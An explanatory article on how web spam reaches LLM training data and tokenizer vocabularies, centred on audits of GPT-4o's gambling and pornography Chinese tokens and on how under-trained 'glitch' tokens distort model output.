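# Cleaning the training data of large language models: how web spam gets through and how filters catch it

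## How web spam reaches a model's training data and vocabulary

Large language models are programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. They learn to do this in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a developer runs a very large body of text through the model and adjusts its internal numbers to improve the predictions. Most of that text comes from the web, and much of the web is spam, which consists of advertisements and filler that people publish to mislead search engines. Data cleaning removes spam and other unwanted text before training starts.

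Spam that survives cleaning can affect both the text a model learns from and its vocabulary, the fixed list of text pieces (tokens) the model uses to read and write. Anyone can inspect a published vocabulary. In the best-known case, Chinese speakers inspected the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-4o in May 2024 and found gambling and pornography phrases throughout it, MIT Technology Review reported in *GPT-4o's Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites* (2024).

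### From a web page to a text file

In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined a Chinese news page in mC4, a public dataset of web text in about a hundred languages. The copy dates from October 2019. Most of the page is a normal article, but its beginning and end are full of spam phrases. One of them, 大发快三, the name of a lottery game, appears 67 times.

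The text of mC4 comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages and the raw material for most open training datasets. A nonprofit of the same name, founded by Gil Elbaz in 2007, publishes a new crawl about once a month. The August 2026 crawl holds 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts (Common Crawl, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). The crawler cannot visit every page, so it chooses addresses partly by harmonic centrality, a measure of how close a site is to the well-linked core of the web. This favours established sites, where spammers most want their text to appear.

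Common Crawl does not judge the quality of the pages it archives. The Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* describes this as deliberate and notes that AI developers therefore train on filtered versions of the archive. The foundation found that at least 64 percent of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 used a filtered version.

The archive offers each page as raw HTML, which includes layout instructions, and as a plain-text extract. The extracts are much smaller, at 5.84 tebibytes compressed in August 2026 against 84.78 for the raw pages. But extraction can remove evidence of spam. Google's spam policies list ways to hide text from visitors while search engines still read it, such as white letters on a white background or a font size of zero. An extractor that only strips out the markup keeps the hidden words and loses the only sign that they were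 invisible.

### How the advertisements get onto ordinary sites

Search engines give weight to a site's reputation, and an illegal casino has none, so its promoters use someone else's. Some hack into a site and either add new pages, which Google calls page injection, or insert text or links into existing pages, which it calls content injection. Others buy the expired web address of a real institution (Google's example is casino content on a former elementary school's site) or copy genuine articles onto their own sites as cover for the spam. Zhang and colleagues do not establish which of these happened to the news page. Spam around a real article could come from either content injection or copying.

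Spammers can also use a respectable site without breaking into it. *Reflected Search Poisoning for Illicit Promotion* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) describes how they exploit websites' search boxes. Many sites repeat a visitor's search term in the title of the results page, even when the search finds nothing, and include the term in the page's web address. A spammer writes an address with an advertisement in place of the search term, then posts links to it around the web. A search engine follows one of these links to a page on a reputable site with the advertisement in its title, and indexes the page. When the researchers searched Google in Chinese for "USA diploma" in September 2023, all of the top 20 results were pages of this kind selling fake certificates.

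In under three months of collecting, Wu and colleagues found 11.9 million distinct advertising texts on 60,638 abused websites, including 1,144 government sites and 854 belonging to educational institutions. About a quarter of the texts advertised sex services, and nearly another quarter advertised gambling. Chinese accounted for 88 percent of the texts, though the researchers note that this share may partly reflect weaker filtering of Chinese spam by Google and Bing. The 11.9 million texts led to only 48,114 contacts (messaging accounts, websites and telephone numbers), or roughly 250 texts for each.

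These figures describe search indexes and do not measure how much of the spam Common Crawl collected. At least one finding, however, suggests a link to a model. MIT Technology Review found that Google had indexed a search page on a US National Institutes of Health website that listed a Chinese pornography site, and the name of that site appeared in at least five of GPT-4o's tokens.

Some spam probably never reaches Common Crawl. Elastic Security Labs' *BADIIS to the Bone* describes a group that took over more than 1,800 Windows web servers, about 8 percent of them government servers, to promote gambling and pornography. Its malware sends spam only to crawlers that identify themselves as belonging to Google, Bing or the Korean search engines Naver and Daum. Common Crawl's crawler uses a different name, so it presumably receives the clean page. The number of hacked servers is therefore a poor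 measure of how much spam a training set contains.

### What cleaning covers, and why the news page passed

Cleaning means removing spam, duplicate text, page clutter such as menus and error messages, and unsafe text such as pornography. Developers use different tools for each, so a pipeline can remove clutter thoroughly while doing almost nothing about spam. Early pipelines had good reason to start with clutter. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced Google's English dataset C4, describes Common Crawl's text as largely gibberish, boilerplate and duplicates. C4's filtering rules reduced a month's crawl from around 20 terabytes to about 750 gigabytes, in part by removing text in other languages.

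mC4 is the multilingual successor to C4, and *mT5* (2020) sets out its rules. A page had to contain at least three lines of 200 or more characters. The pipeline removed lines that recurred across documents, dropped any page containing a word from a list of "bad words", and dropped pages whose main language the software could not identify with at least 70 percent confidence.

The news page could pass all of these rules. The normal article on the page supplies the long lines. The spam is in Chinese, like the article, so it does not affect language detection. A list of obscenities would probably not include the name of a lottery game. Removing repeated lines helps only when the same line appears in another document, and spammers can vary the wording. The page's most obvious defect is that one phrase occurs 67 times, but none of the rules checks for repetition within a page.

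It was not a freak case either. Zhang and colleagues put the polluted share of mC4's Chinese text at 2.14 percent.

### How a slogan becomes a token

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, each with its own number. A token may be a word, part of a word or a whole phrase. Developers build the tokenizer's vocabulary from a sample of text before training the model, usually with byte-pair encoding (BPE). As *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025) explains, BPE starts with the smallest units and counts every neighbouring pair. It joins the most frequent pair into a new token wherever it occurs and adds that token to the vocabulary. It then repeats the count and the merge until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers have chosen.

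Take an invented corpus of four pages, the last of which has a gambling slogan pasted after its text:

```
Page 1: the river rose
Page 2: a boat on the river
Page 3: the river froze
Page 4: market news winbig winbig winbig winbig winbig winbig
```

Let the smallest units be single letters, let no token cross a space, and settle ties by taking the pair that comes first in the text. Each neighbouring pair of letters in "winbig" occurs six times. The commonest pairs in the ordinary text, those in "the" and "river", occur three times each. The first five merges are therefore:

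| Merge | Pair joined | Occurrences | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | w + i | 6 | wi |
| 2 | wi + n | 6 | win |
| 3 | win + b | 6 | winb |
| 4 | winb + i | 6 | winbi |
| 5 | winbi + g | 6 | winbig |

The next two merges produce "the", and "river" isn't complete until the eleventh merge. If the developer stops at five new tokens, the slogan "winbig" has its own token but no ordinary word does, even though "river" appears on three pages and "winbig" on one.

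BPE counts how often a pair occurs, whether the occurrences come from six pages or from one. Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026), in *From Where Words Come*, observed the same effect in tokenizers for code. They trained a standard BPE tokenizer on about 36,000 files and recorded how many projects contained each merged pair. Within the first 5,000 merges, the vocabulary already included "FHIR", from a single project of that name, and "chordie", from a collection of guitar tools. They also tried multiplying each pair's frequency by the logarithm of the number of projects that contain it. On the pages above, that method would score every pair in "winbig" zero, because the logarithm of one is zero. It would do much less against a slogan that spammers had pasted onto thousands of sites.

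Most real tokenizers start from bytes, the units in which computers store text. A Chinese character usually takes three bytes, so the first merges build characters, and later ones join characters into words and phrases. A slogan can become a single token more easily in Chinese than in English. Tokenizers generally split text at spaces and punctuation before counting pairs, so a four-word English slogan normally becomes at least four tokens. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so a whole slogan can become one token.

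A vocabulary full of spam is therefore weaker evidence about the training text than it seems. In the invented corpus, all five new tokens come from spam, though three of the four pages are clean. More than 90 of GPT-4o's 100 longest Chinese tokens came from spam, and Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem* (2024) wrongly concluded that such phrases made up 90 percent of the language used to train the model. In the comments, one reader objected that spammers repeat long phrases a lot. Another, Dominik Lukes, pointed out that the figure was true of neither the tokenizer's data nor the model's, which are two different sets of text.

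### The tokenizer and the model train separately

Karpathy and Turgutlu stress that the tokenizer is separate from the language model and has its own training set. Once the vocabulary is final, the developer runs the model's training text through the tokenizer, which turns it into a long sequence of token numbers. Pretraining uses only that sequence.

A model represents each token with an embedding, a list of numbers stored as one row of a table. Each row starts out random, and training gradually adjusts it as the token appears in the text. If a token never appears, its row never acquires any meaning.

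Suppose "winbig" has a token. If the developer pretrains the model on the same uncleaned pages, the slogan appears often and the model learns what usually surrounds it, which is mostly more spam. If the developer cleans the pages after building the vocabulary, the slogan disappears from the text but its token stays in the vocabulary. The token is then under-trained, meaning that it appears rarely or never in the training text, and the model cannot interpret it.

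The tokenizer's training text can differ from the model's because a developer may deliberately give the tokenizer a larger share of some languages, so that text in those languages takes fewer tokens. The tokenizer may also have learned from text that the final spam filters would have rejected. Sander Land, a machine-learning engineer at the AI company Cohere, told MIT Technology Review that developers usually train the tokenizer early, then work on the model for months while the filters improve.

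After pretraining, the developer fine-tunes the model by training it further on smaller, more selective sets of text, such as example conversations. These seldom include gambling slogans. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training data, but Zhang and colleagues suspect that the spam phrases were common in pretraining and absent from the later stages. Fine-tuning on clean text does not remove the slogans from the vocabulary, which normally stays fixed once the developer has built the tokenizer.

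## Inspecting a vocabulary for contamination: GPT-4o's Chinese tokens

OpenAI publishes GPT-4o's vocabulary, which customers use to estimate their bills because they pay by the token. The list has about 200,000 entries, but an auditor can find spam without reading them all. The auditor selects the entries in one language, sorts them by length, reads the longest, looks up the doubtful ones and counts the spam entries.

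### Loading and sorting the list

MIT Technology Review reported that Tianle Cai, a PhD student at Princeton University, extracted GPT-4o's longest Chinese tokens on May 14, 2024, the day after OpenAI released the model. Cai used a short Python script, which the GitHub user leavyli copied the next day. The script loads the vocabulary with tiktoken, OpenAI's tokenizer library, then turns each token number back into text and records its length.

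OpenAI has published more than one vocabulary, so the auditor has to load the right one. According to OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, GPT-4o uses o200k_base, while GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 use the older cl100k_base. An auditor who loads the older vocabulary by mistake will find no Chinese spam.

Picking out a language is harder than it sounds. Cai's script imports langdetect, a program that guesses the language of a text, and such programs do badly on single words. Henry Luo, a researcher in Hong Kong, used similar tools to sort GPT-4o's long tokens by language. A reader of Language Log noticed that Luo's German list included "undergraduate" and the Italian one "adipiscing", which comes from the mock Latin that designers use as filler. Chinese is easier, because a script can test for the characters themselves:

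```
import re, tiktoken

enc = tiktoken.get_encoding("o200k_base")
han = re.compile(r"[\u4e00-\u9fff]")
rows = []
for i in range(enc.n_vocab):
    try:
        text = enc.decode_single_token_bytes(i).decode("utf-8")
    except (KeyError, UnicodeDecodeError):
        continue
    n = len(han.findall(text))
    if n > 2:
        rows.append((n, i, text))

print(len(rows))
for n, i, text in sorted(rows, reverse=True)[:100]:
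    print(n, i, text)
```

This code counts the tokens with more than two Chinese characters and prints the 100 longest. It skips tokens that contain only part of a character. It also includes some Japanese tokens, because Japanese uses many of the same characters.

### Reading the longest entries

Of the 100 tokens on Cai's list, only three were phrases people use in everyday conversation. The longest token, which MIT Technology Review counted as 10.5 Chinese characters (the half is presumably the space at the start), means "free Japanese porn video to watch". Others mean "Beijing race car betting" and "China welfare lottery every day". OpenAI did not answer the magazine's questions before publication.

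The few tokens that concerned neither pornography nor gambling included "socialism with Chinese characteristics" and "People's Republic of China", according to the magazine's follow-up article, which Language Log quotes. These tokens suggest that the text also included a lot of Chinese state media.

Sorting tokens by length brings this kind of material to the top, because most Chinese words have only one or two characters, and few writers besides advertisers and government departments repeat longer phrases word for word. The 100 longest tokens are therefore useful for finding contamination, but they overstate how much of the whole vocabulary is contaminated.

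Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Tokenizer Bias*, took a more even sample of GPT-4o's vocabulary by drawing up to 20 Chinese tokens of each length. This gave them 20 tokens of each length from two to nine characters, four of ten characters and two of eleven. Most of the long ones still concerned gaming or pornography. Researchers who spoke to MIT Technology Review also found these topics, to a significant degree, among tokens of only three characters.

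### Comparing other vocabularies and languages

The Chinese list alone isn't enough to tell whether OpenAI was careless or whether any large sample of web text would produce the same result. GPT-4's vocabulary is the obvious comparison. Zhengyang Geng, a PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University, told MIT Technology Review that its longest Chinese tokens were common terms such as "life cycles" and "auto-generation". Zhang and colleagues, whose study of polluted Chinese tokens is the most thorough so far, found no polluted tokens in GPT-4's vocabulary and suggest that OpenAI may have trained that model's tokenizer on clean text.

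Another explanation is that GPT-4's vocabulary has very little room for Chinese phrases. Meta built Llama 3's vocabulary by adding 28,000 tokens to GPT-4's 100,000, so GPT-4 can't have more long Chinese tokens than Llama 3 does. Counts from Zhang and colleagues imply that Llama 3 has only about 104 Chinese tokens of three or more characters, whereas GPT-4o has about 1,660. Only the most frequent phrases got into GPT-4's vocabulary, so the text behind its tokenizer could have contained plenty of spam that ranked a little lower.

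Other languages in GPT-4o's vocabulary make a better comparison, because their tokens come from the same tokenizer as the Chinese tokens. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures who speaks Hindi and Bengali, looked at the longest tokens in both languages. They included "Narendra", "Pakistan" and common English terms such as "Prime Minister" and "university", and had none of the contamination found in the Chinese tokens. Das thinks this is because websites in these languages are mostly news and few spammers bother with them. If so, the Hindi tokens are clean because the Hindi web has less spam, and OpenAI may have filtered Hindi no better than Chinese.

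Reports conflict on how contaminated the Korean tokens are, and nobody appears to have counted the contaminated ones. MIT Technology Review mentioned an X user who had seen a similar amount of pornography and gambling among the Korean tokens, and Zhang and colleagues cite that article as evidence that the problem extends beyond Chinese. But a Language Log reader described the longest Korean tokens as mostly mundane, including dozens of common verbs with formal endings and some English words in Korean spelling.

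### Labelling every Chinese token

Counting the spam tokens in a whole vocabulary requires a definition of spam, which Cai's list did not need because nobody would dispute its examples. Zhang and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and three other institutions, developed their definition with a panel of six people holding doctorates in subjects including philosophy, sociology, Chinese linguistics and computer science. They define a polluted Chinese token as one that encodes "undesirable, uncommon, or useless content" from the standpoint of mainstream Chinese linguistics. Pornography and gambling count as undesirable. Their example of an uncommon phrase is "big banana", and their example of a useless one is "leave something for the master".

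The panel then divided polluted tokens into five categories. The counts below are for GPT-4o's long Chinese tokens, those with more than two Chinese characters.

| Category | Example, in translation | Tokens | Share of long Chinese tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content | "green grass" | 219 | 13.2% |
| Online gambling | "everyday lottery" | 459 | 27.7% |
| Unofficial online games | "Legend private server" | 14 | 0.84% |
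| Online video | "watch online" | 47 | 2.83% |
| Anomalous | "leave something for the master" | 34 | 2.05% |
| All five | | 773 | 46.6% |

Twelve native speakers, the six experts and six undergraduates, labelled the tokens. They had to look some of them up. "Green grass" (青青草), for example, seems innocent but is the name of well-known pornographic software. When the labellers were unsure of a token, they searched Google for it in a private browser window, using quotation marks to force an exact match. If at least three of the first five results were pornography or gambling, they labelled the token accordingly.

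The choice of search engine can affect whether a token looks contaminated. GPT-4o's token 菲律宾申博 is the name of an offshore gambling site, but mainstream Chinese services redirect searches for it to pages about applying for a PhD in the Philippines, because 申博 can also mean "apply for a PhD". Someone who looked it up on one of those services would probably mark it as clean.

The search rule classifies a phrase by the kinds of web pages it appears on. That suits an audit that traces where the tokenizer's text came from, but it would be a poor way to decide which words to delete from a dataset. For example, "watch online" counts as polluted, though many legitimate sites use it. The labels are also partly subjective. Zhang and colleagues told the labellers that no label was absolutely correct and that they wanted each person's own understanding.

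### Why the published percentage changed

Two versions of this study give different figures for the share of GPT-4o's long Chinese tokens related to pornography or gambling. The version that Zhang and colleagues presented in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, gives "more than 23%", while the revised text of October 2026 gives "more than 40%".

Zhang and colleagues do not explain the change. Both versions include the counts above, in which adult content and gambling add up to 678 tokens, or 40.9 percent. The lower figure probably comes from a different table, which describes 3,920 labelled Chinese tokens. Of these, 912, or 23.3 percent, fall into one of the five categories. That set seems to include two-character tokens, most of which are ordinary words. The figure to cite is therefore 40.9 percent for pornography and gambling, or 46.6 percent for all five categories.

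The counts of long tokens do not match. If the 773 polluted tokens are 46.6 percent of the long ones, there are about 1,660 long tokens. A screenshot of the labelling tool shows 2,618 tokens of two characters and only 923 longer ones, though it may show only part of the list. If 923 were the full number, the polluted share would be 84 percent. Readers can check this in a minute by running the script above, which first prints an independent count of long tokens.

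The 773 tokens make up less than 0.4 percent of GPT-4o's vocabulary. Someone who uses the model only in English may never encounter one.

### Counts for other models

Zhang and colleagues could label GPT-4o's Chinese tokens by hand, but Chinese-made models have far too many Chinese tokens for that. GLM-4, from the Beijing company Zhipu AI, has about 28,000. The researchers therefore used the hand-made labels to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter version of GLM-4 as a detector. They could not use a GPT model because GPT models misread their own polluted tokens.

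A token alone gives the detector little information, as with "green grass". So for each token, a program fetches the first ten Google results and puts their titles, snippets and addresses into the prompt, together with the five categories and the steps for deciding between them. The model then assigns the token to a category. The table gives the results for the other vocabularies, with the human labels for the two OpenAI ones. The last column is approximate and is calculated from the two before it.

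| Vocabulary | Polluted long tokens | Share of long Chinese tokens | Long Chinese tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1, o3, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, o4-mini | 773 | 46.6% | 1,660 |
| BLOOM | 118 | 1.68% | 7,000 |
| Qwen2, 2.5 and 3 | 48 | 1.00% | 4,800 |
| GLM-4 | 19 | 0.25% | 7,600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 17 | 0.17% | 10,000 |
| Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.2 | 6 | 5.77% | 104 |
| MiniCPM | 6 | 5.77% | 104 |
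| Gemma 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.08% | 1,250 |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo | 0 | 0% | at most 104 |

DeepSeek's vocabulary has about six times as many long Chinese tokens as GPT-4o's, but only 17 of them are polluted, compared with 773 of GPT-4o's. So a developer can build a large Chinese vocabulary without filling it with slogans. Llama's 5.77 percent looks high only because its vocabulary has so few long Chinese tokens. MiniCPM, a family of small Chinese models, has the same polluted tokens as Llama, so the version in the study probably used Llama's vocabulary.

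The small numbers in the middle of the table are probably too high as counts of spam. DeepSeek's 17 include the Chinese for "sexual disease" and "play game". GLM-4's 19 include iQiYi, a mainstream video service, and a recipe phrase about heating oil in a pan. Gemma's only polluted token means "of game". BLOOM, an open multilingual model from 2022, has 118, of which 106 are in the anomalous category. Zhang and colleagues held back a fifth of the labels to validate the detector but give no accuracy figure for it, and these examples suggest it flags a fair number of harmless phrases. If so, the gap between GPT-4o and the others is wider than the table shows.

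Even a clean vocabulary need not mean clean training text. The developers of Qwen, at Alibaba, started from OpenAI's older list and added common Chinese characters and words. A developer who adds common words in this way can leave out most slogans however much spam the text contains. (Qwen still has 13 gambling tokens, and more than half of its 48 come from online games.)

Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models also use GPT-4o's vocabulary. GPT-6 may use it too, but OpenAI has not confirmed which tokenizer the model uses. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) points to an experiment by William Liu, who ran 31 test files through seven models from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6. Each file had the same token count in every model, 44,794 in all. This makes a new tokenizer unlikely but does not rule out a small change. If OpenAI had removed only the gambling slogans,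 the counts would change only for files that contain them.

### From a token's number to its frequency

BPE adds the most frequent pair to the vocabulary first, so tokens with low numbers are generally more common than tokens with high ones. Zhang and colleagues used this order to estimate how often a phrase occurred in text they could not see.

They started from Zipf's law, the observation that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. The second most common word occurs about half as often as the first, and the tenth about a tenth as often. If token numbers behaved like ranks, a plot of frequency against token number on logarithmic scales would be a straight line. To test this, they trained BPE tokenizers on public datasets and counted how often each token occurred. The points formed a band with fairly straight edges rather than a line.

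They therefore fitted three lines, for the bottom, middle and top of the band. Each has the form

```
frequency = e^a × (token number)^b
```

where a and b come from quantile regression. Ordinary regression treats errors above and below the line alike. Quantile regression weights them differently. For the top line the weight was 0.999 for points above and 0.001 for points below, so a point above the line costs 999 times as much as one equally far below it. The line that minimises the total cost has about 99.9 percent of the points beneath it. The bottom line has about 1 percent beneath it, and the middle line half.

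BPE also limits how often a token can occur. A phrase cannot occur more often than any of its parts, or less often than any longer phrase that contains it. If "win" occurs ten times in a text and "winbigger" four times, "winbig" must occur between four and ten times. These counts are of the letters, however the tokenizer finally splits them. A phrase can occur exactly as often as its parts, as in the text "ab ab", where "a", "b" and "ab" each occur twice.

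Zhang and colleagues checked that the real frequencies fell within these limits and took this as support for the fitted lines. This is weak support, since real frequencies must fall within the limits regardless of which lines are fitted. Outsiders also can't calculate the limits for GPT-4o, because they would need the frequencies of the neighbouring tokens.

A better test is whether the top and bottom lines from one dataset can predict the range of each token's frequency in another. The test used four public datasets, the Pile, C4, Dolma and Roots, each mixed with Chinese web pages at 10 percent. Among the Pile, C4 and Roots, the true frequency fell inside the predicted range at least 96 percent of the time. For Dolma, that figure was only 60 to 69 percent.

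Their explanation is that Dolma's band is wider, with top and bottom lines that differ in slope by 0.68. But the Pile's lines differ by 0.66, and predictions for the Pile worked well. So it is hard to tell in advance which datasets the method will fail on, and GPT-4o's could be one of them. A success in this test also means only that the true value fell within a range wide enough to hold nearly all tokens, not that the middle line, which supplies the estimates, is close to it.

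The test on mC4, the dataset that contains the spam-filled news page, comes nearer to that. Zhang and colleagues trained a tokenizer on part of mC4, ran the detector on its vocabulary, and read each token's frequency off the middle line. They then multiplied each frequency by the token's length in bytes and added up the results:

```
polluted share = total for polluted tokens ÷ total for all Chinese tokens
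```

The estimate was 3.13 percent, nearly 50 percent higher than the true value of 2.14 percent. That is respectable for a method that uses only a list of tokens, but the estimates for individual categories were less reliable. An auditor could use the method to distinguish 2 percent from 20 percent, but not from 3 percent.

### The estimate for one performer

Zhang and colleagues estimate only a small part of the spam in GPT-4o's data, the pages about a Japanese pornographic actress whose five-character Chinese name is token 185,946. They chose the name because three shorter pieces of it are also tokens and occur almost nowhere else, so all four tokens trace back to the same kind of page.

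The middle line gives the name a share of 0.000085 percent, or about one part in 1.2 million, based on the token's number. They then collected pages containing the name from Common Crawl and measured the name's share of the text on those pages. They do not print this second share, but it must be about 0.017 percent, because dividing 0.000085 percent by it gives their answer of 0.5 percent.

To check the answer, Zhang and colleagues mixed such pages into the Pile at 0.5 percent and trained a new tokenizer. The name became token 181,497, close to its real position of 185,946, and the three shorter pieces also landed near their real positions. Larger or smaller proportions gave clearly different numbers. This shows that the arithmetic is consistent for a dataset like the Pile, but not that OpenAI's text resembles the Pile. Zhang and colleagues think it probably does, because both come from the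 internet, but they acknowledge that only OpenAI could verify the result.

It is also unclear whether the 0.5 percent is a share of GPT-4o's Chinese training data or of all its training data. The formula divides by Chinese tokens, and the paper's introduction describes the result as a share of the Chinese data. But the check added the pages to the Pile, which is mostly English, as 0.5 percent of the whole. If Chinese made up 5 percent of OpenAI's text, pages that were 0.5 percent of all the text would be 10 percent of the Chinese text.

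Zhang and colleagues' related claim that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as 您好, a polite "hello" (token 188,633), has a clearer problem. The two token numbers differ by less than 1.5 percent, so any smooth line would give the two tokens nearly the same frequency. The factor of 2.6 seems to come from the weighting by length, since the name has five characters and the greeting two. If so, the name takes up more than twice as much text as the greeting but occurs about equally often. Even equal frequency would be odd for any normal sample of Chinese.

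Several of the assumptions can't be tested from outside OpenAI. The second step assumes that the name is as frequent on the pages OpenAI collected as on those in Common Crawl. If spammers had repeated it twice as often on OpenAI's pages, the same token number would imply half as much text, or 0.25 percent. OpenAI may also have removed duplicates or given some languages extra weight before training the tokenizer, and either would shift the token numbers.

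The largest unknown is whether OpenAI filtered the text after building the vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues present the 0.5 percent as an estimate for pretraining data, but a token's ID number reflects only the text used to build the vocabulary.

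## How contaminated tokens lead to wrong output

A gambling slogan in the vocabulary does no harm until a user's text contains it or the model produces it.

A person who sees an unfamiliar brand name can still spell it or guess at its parts. The model receives only the token's embedding, not its characters, and the embedding is of little use if the token is under-trained.

### Why a rare token is hard both to read and to write

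Most large models keep two tables of embeddings. From the input rows of the tokens it has read, the model computes another list of numbers, h, which represents the text so far. It then compares h with every row of the output table to decide which token is likely to come next. If u_i is the output row of token i:

```
score_i = u_i · h
p_i     = exp(score_i) ÷ (sum of exp(score) over all tokens)
```

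The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. After each prediction, training changes the output rows. In the simplest training method, the change is:

```
change in u_i = −η (p_i − y_i) h
```

Here η is a small step size, and y_i is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all the others. The row of the correct token moves towards h, so the token becomes more likely in similar contexts. Every other row moves away from h. In a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens with equal probabilities, p_i is 1/200,000, so one appearance moves a token's row about 200,000 times as far as one non-appearance. If a token never appears, its row moves slightly away from h at every prediction, and eventually the model almost never produces that token.

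Training examples never adjust the input row of such a token, so its starting values change only through weight decay, which many developers use to shrink the numbers slightly at every step. If each step removes one part in 100,000, about 37 percent of the row's length is left after 100,000 steps. When a user types the token, the model's response to it is more or less arbitrary.

Tokens can also be under-trained when nobody removes the spam, because BPE keeps the intermediate pieces of longer tokens. In the invented corpus where BPE built "winbig" in five merges, "winbi" also became a token. The tokenizer applies the fifth merge wherever it can, so "winbi" never occurs on its own in the model's training text. Such leftover tokens can come from ordinary text too. GPT-4o has one for "CHANTABILITY", the end of "MERCHANTABILITY", a word common in software licences, and misspells it as "Chanceability".

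### SolidGoldMagikarp

In January 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins sorted the embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J, two models with public weights, into clusters of similar tokens. They looked up the token nearest the centre of each cluster, expecting a typical member, and kept finding the same few odd strings. One was " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a space at the front. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat it, ChatGPT answered "distribute" (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023, *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*).

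They then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the vocabulary's 50,257 tokens. This left a few thousand suspect tokens, which a second round with ChatGPT reduced to 374. Of these, 241 were mostly fragments such as "ignty", which ChatGPT completed to "sovereignty". The other 133 produced evasions, unrelated words and sometimes abuse, as when GPT-3 answered a request to repeat "StreamerBot" with "You're a jerk."

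Readers of the post traced several of the strings to r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards, one number per comment. Some members had posted tens of thousands of times, so their usernames were frequent enough to become tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins partly explain the problem by saying that OpenAI built the vocabulary from scraped web text and trained the models on a more selective set, which may have left such pages out. The exclusion seems to have been incomplete, because ChatGPT repeated " TheNitromeFan", a counter's username, as "182", and a model that had seen the name a few times on counting pages would be expected to produce a number.

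The problem continued after GPT-3. GPT-4 misread " davidjl" as "jndl" or "JDL", according to Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*. The token probably comes from the r/counting user davidjl123, who posted there 163,477 times. So GPT-4's vocabulary has at least one under-trained token, even though it contains no Chinese spam.

The strings look nothing like ordinary English, but a follow-up experiment rules that out as the cause. In *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) gave three models a few examples of a string followed by its copy, then a new string to copy. They used 85 of the odd tokens, 100 English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits.

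| Model | Odd tokens copied | English words copied | Nonsense strings copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 21% | 82% | 89% |
| GPT-2 XL | 51% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-J | 20% | 100% | 100% |

The nonsense strings were probably absent from training too, but the tokenizer splits them into short, familiar pieces that the model can copy one at a time. The model can't copy " SolidGoldMagikarp" this way because the tokenizer keeps it as a single token.

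The same work showed that such tokens are hard to find by their position in the embedding table, because that position varies from model to model. In GPT-J they sit almost exactly at the average of all the embeddings, about 0.06 units away, compared with 1.0 for a typical token. In GPT-2 XL they are among the farthest from the average. Rumbelow and Watkins suggest that these tokens' embeddings stay near their starting values, which differ between models.

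### Finding under-trained tokens from the weights

An auditor therefore needs a reference point within each model. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), by Sander Land and Max Bartolo, provides one through a three-step method, which starts with tokens that cannot have appeared in training.

1. Check the tokenizer. Convert each token to text and back again. Some tokens do not survive the round trip, because they hold only part of a character or because the tokenizer always splits their text differently. A user can't type these, so the auditor sets them aside.
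2. Score the rest from the model's weights. Take entries that no valid text can produce, such as unused placeholders or byte values that the standard text encoding never uses, and average their output rows. Then measure how close every other token's output row is to that average. If the model has a separate input table, the length of the input row is another possible score, since weight decay shortens rows that training never touches.
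3. Confirm by prompting. Ask the model to repeat each of the most suspicious tokens, and see how much probability it gives to the right one.

The second step works because training changes the output rows of all unused tokens in nearly the same way. It pushes each row slightly away from every h, so the rows drift in the same direction and end up close together.

Low scores could have another cause, so Land and Bartolo checked them on OLMo, an open model whose training text is public. They compared each token's score with how often the token occurred in that text. Across the models they examined, roughly 0.1 to 1 percent of the vocabulary was severely under-trained.

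A comparison of GPT-J with GPT-NeoX suggests that the choice of tokenizer affects how many under-trained tokens a model has. The research group EleutherAI trained both models on the Pile, but GPT-J uses GPT-2's vocabulary, while GPT-NeoX uses one built from the Pile itself. GPT-J has many more under-trained tokens.

Outsiders can carry out the first step on any published vocabulary, but the second step requires the model's weights. OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's weights, so outsiders can only prompt the model.

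### What GPT models do with the gambling tokens

Zhang and colleagues tested this systematically by asking ten OpenAI models, in Chinese, to explain and to repeat both normal and polluted Chinese tokens. A repetition counted as correct only if it matched the token exactly. DeepSeek-V3, which has none of GPT-4o's polluted tokens in its vocabulary, judged the explanations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

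| Model | Explain, normal | Explain, polluted | Repeat, normal | Repeat, polluted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.1 | 72.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 43.7 | 96.0 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.8 | 31.2 | 91.0 | 35.4 |
| o1-mini | 85.6 | 28.9 | 94.3 | 46.7 |
| o3-mini | 89.0 | 30.7 | 89.6 | 33.1 |
| o4-mini | 91.4 | 39.7 | 92.6 | 36.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 81.8 | 47.9 | 97.1 | 60.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2 | 46.2 | 96.7 | 51.7 |
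| GPT-4.1-mini | 88.6 | 34.5 | 94.0 | 39.1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 86.3 | 33.7 | 92.9 | 46.0 |

GPT-4 Turbo, the control, has the older vocabulary, so its tokenizer splits the same slogans into several ordinary pieces, and the model repeats every slogan. Copying a phrase doesn't require knowing what it means, so GPT-4o's failures must have something to do with how it represents the phrase.

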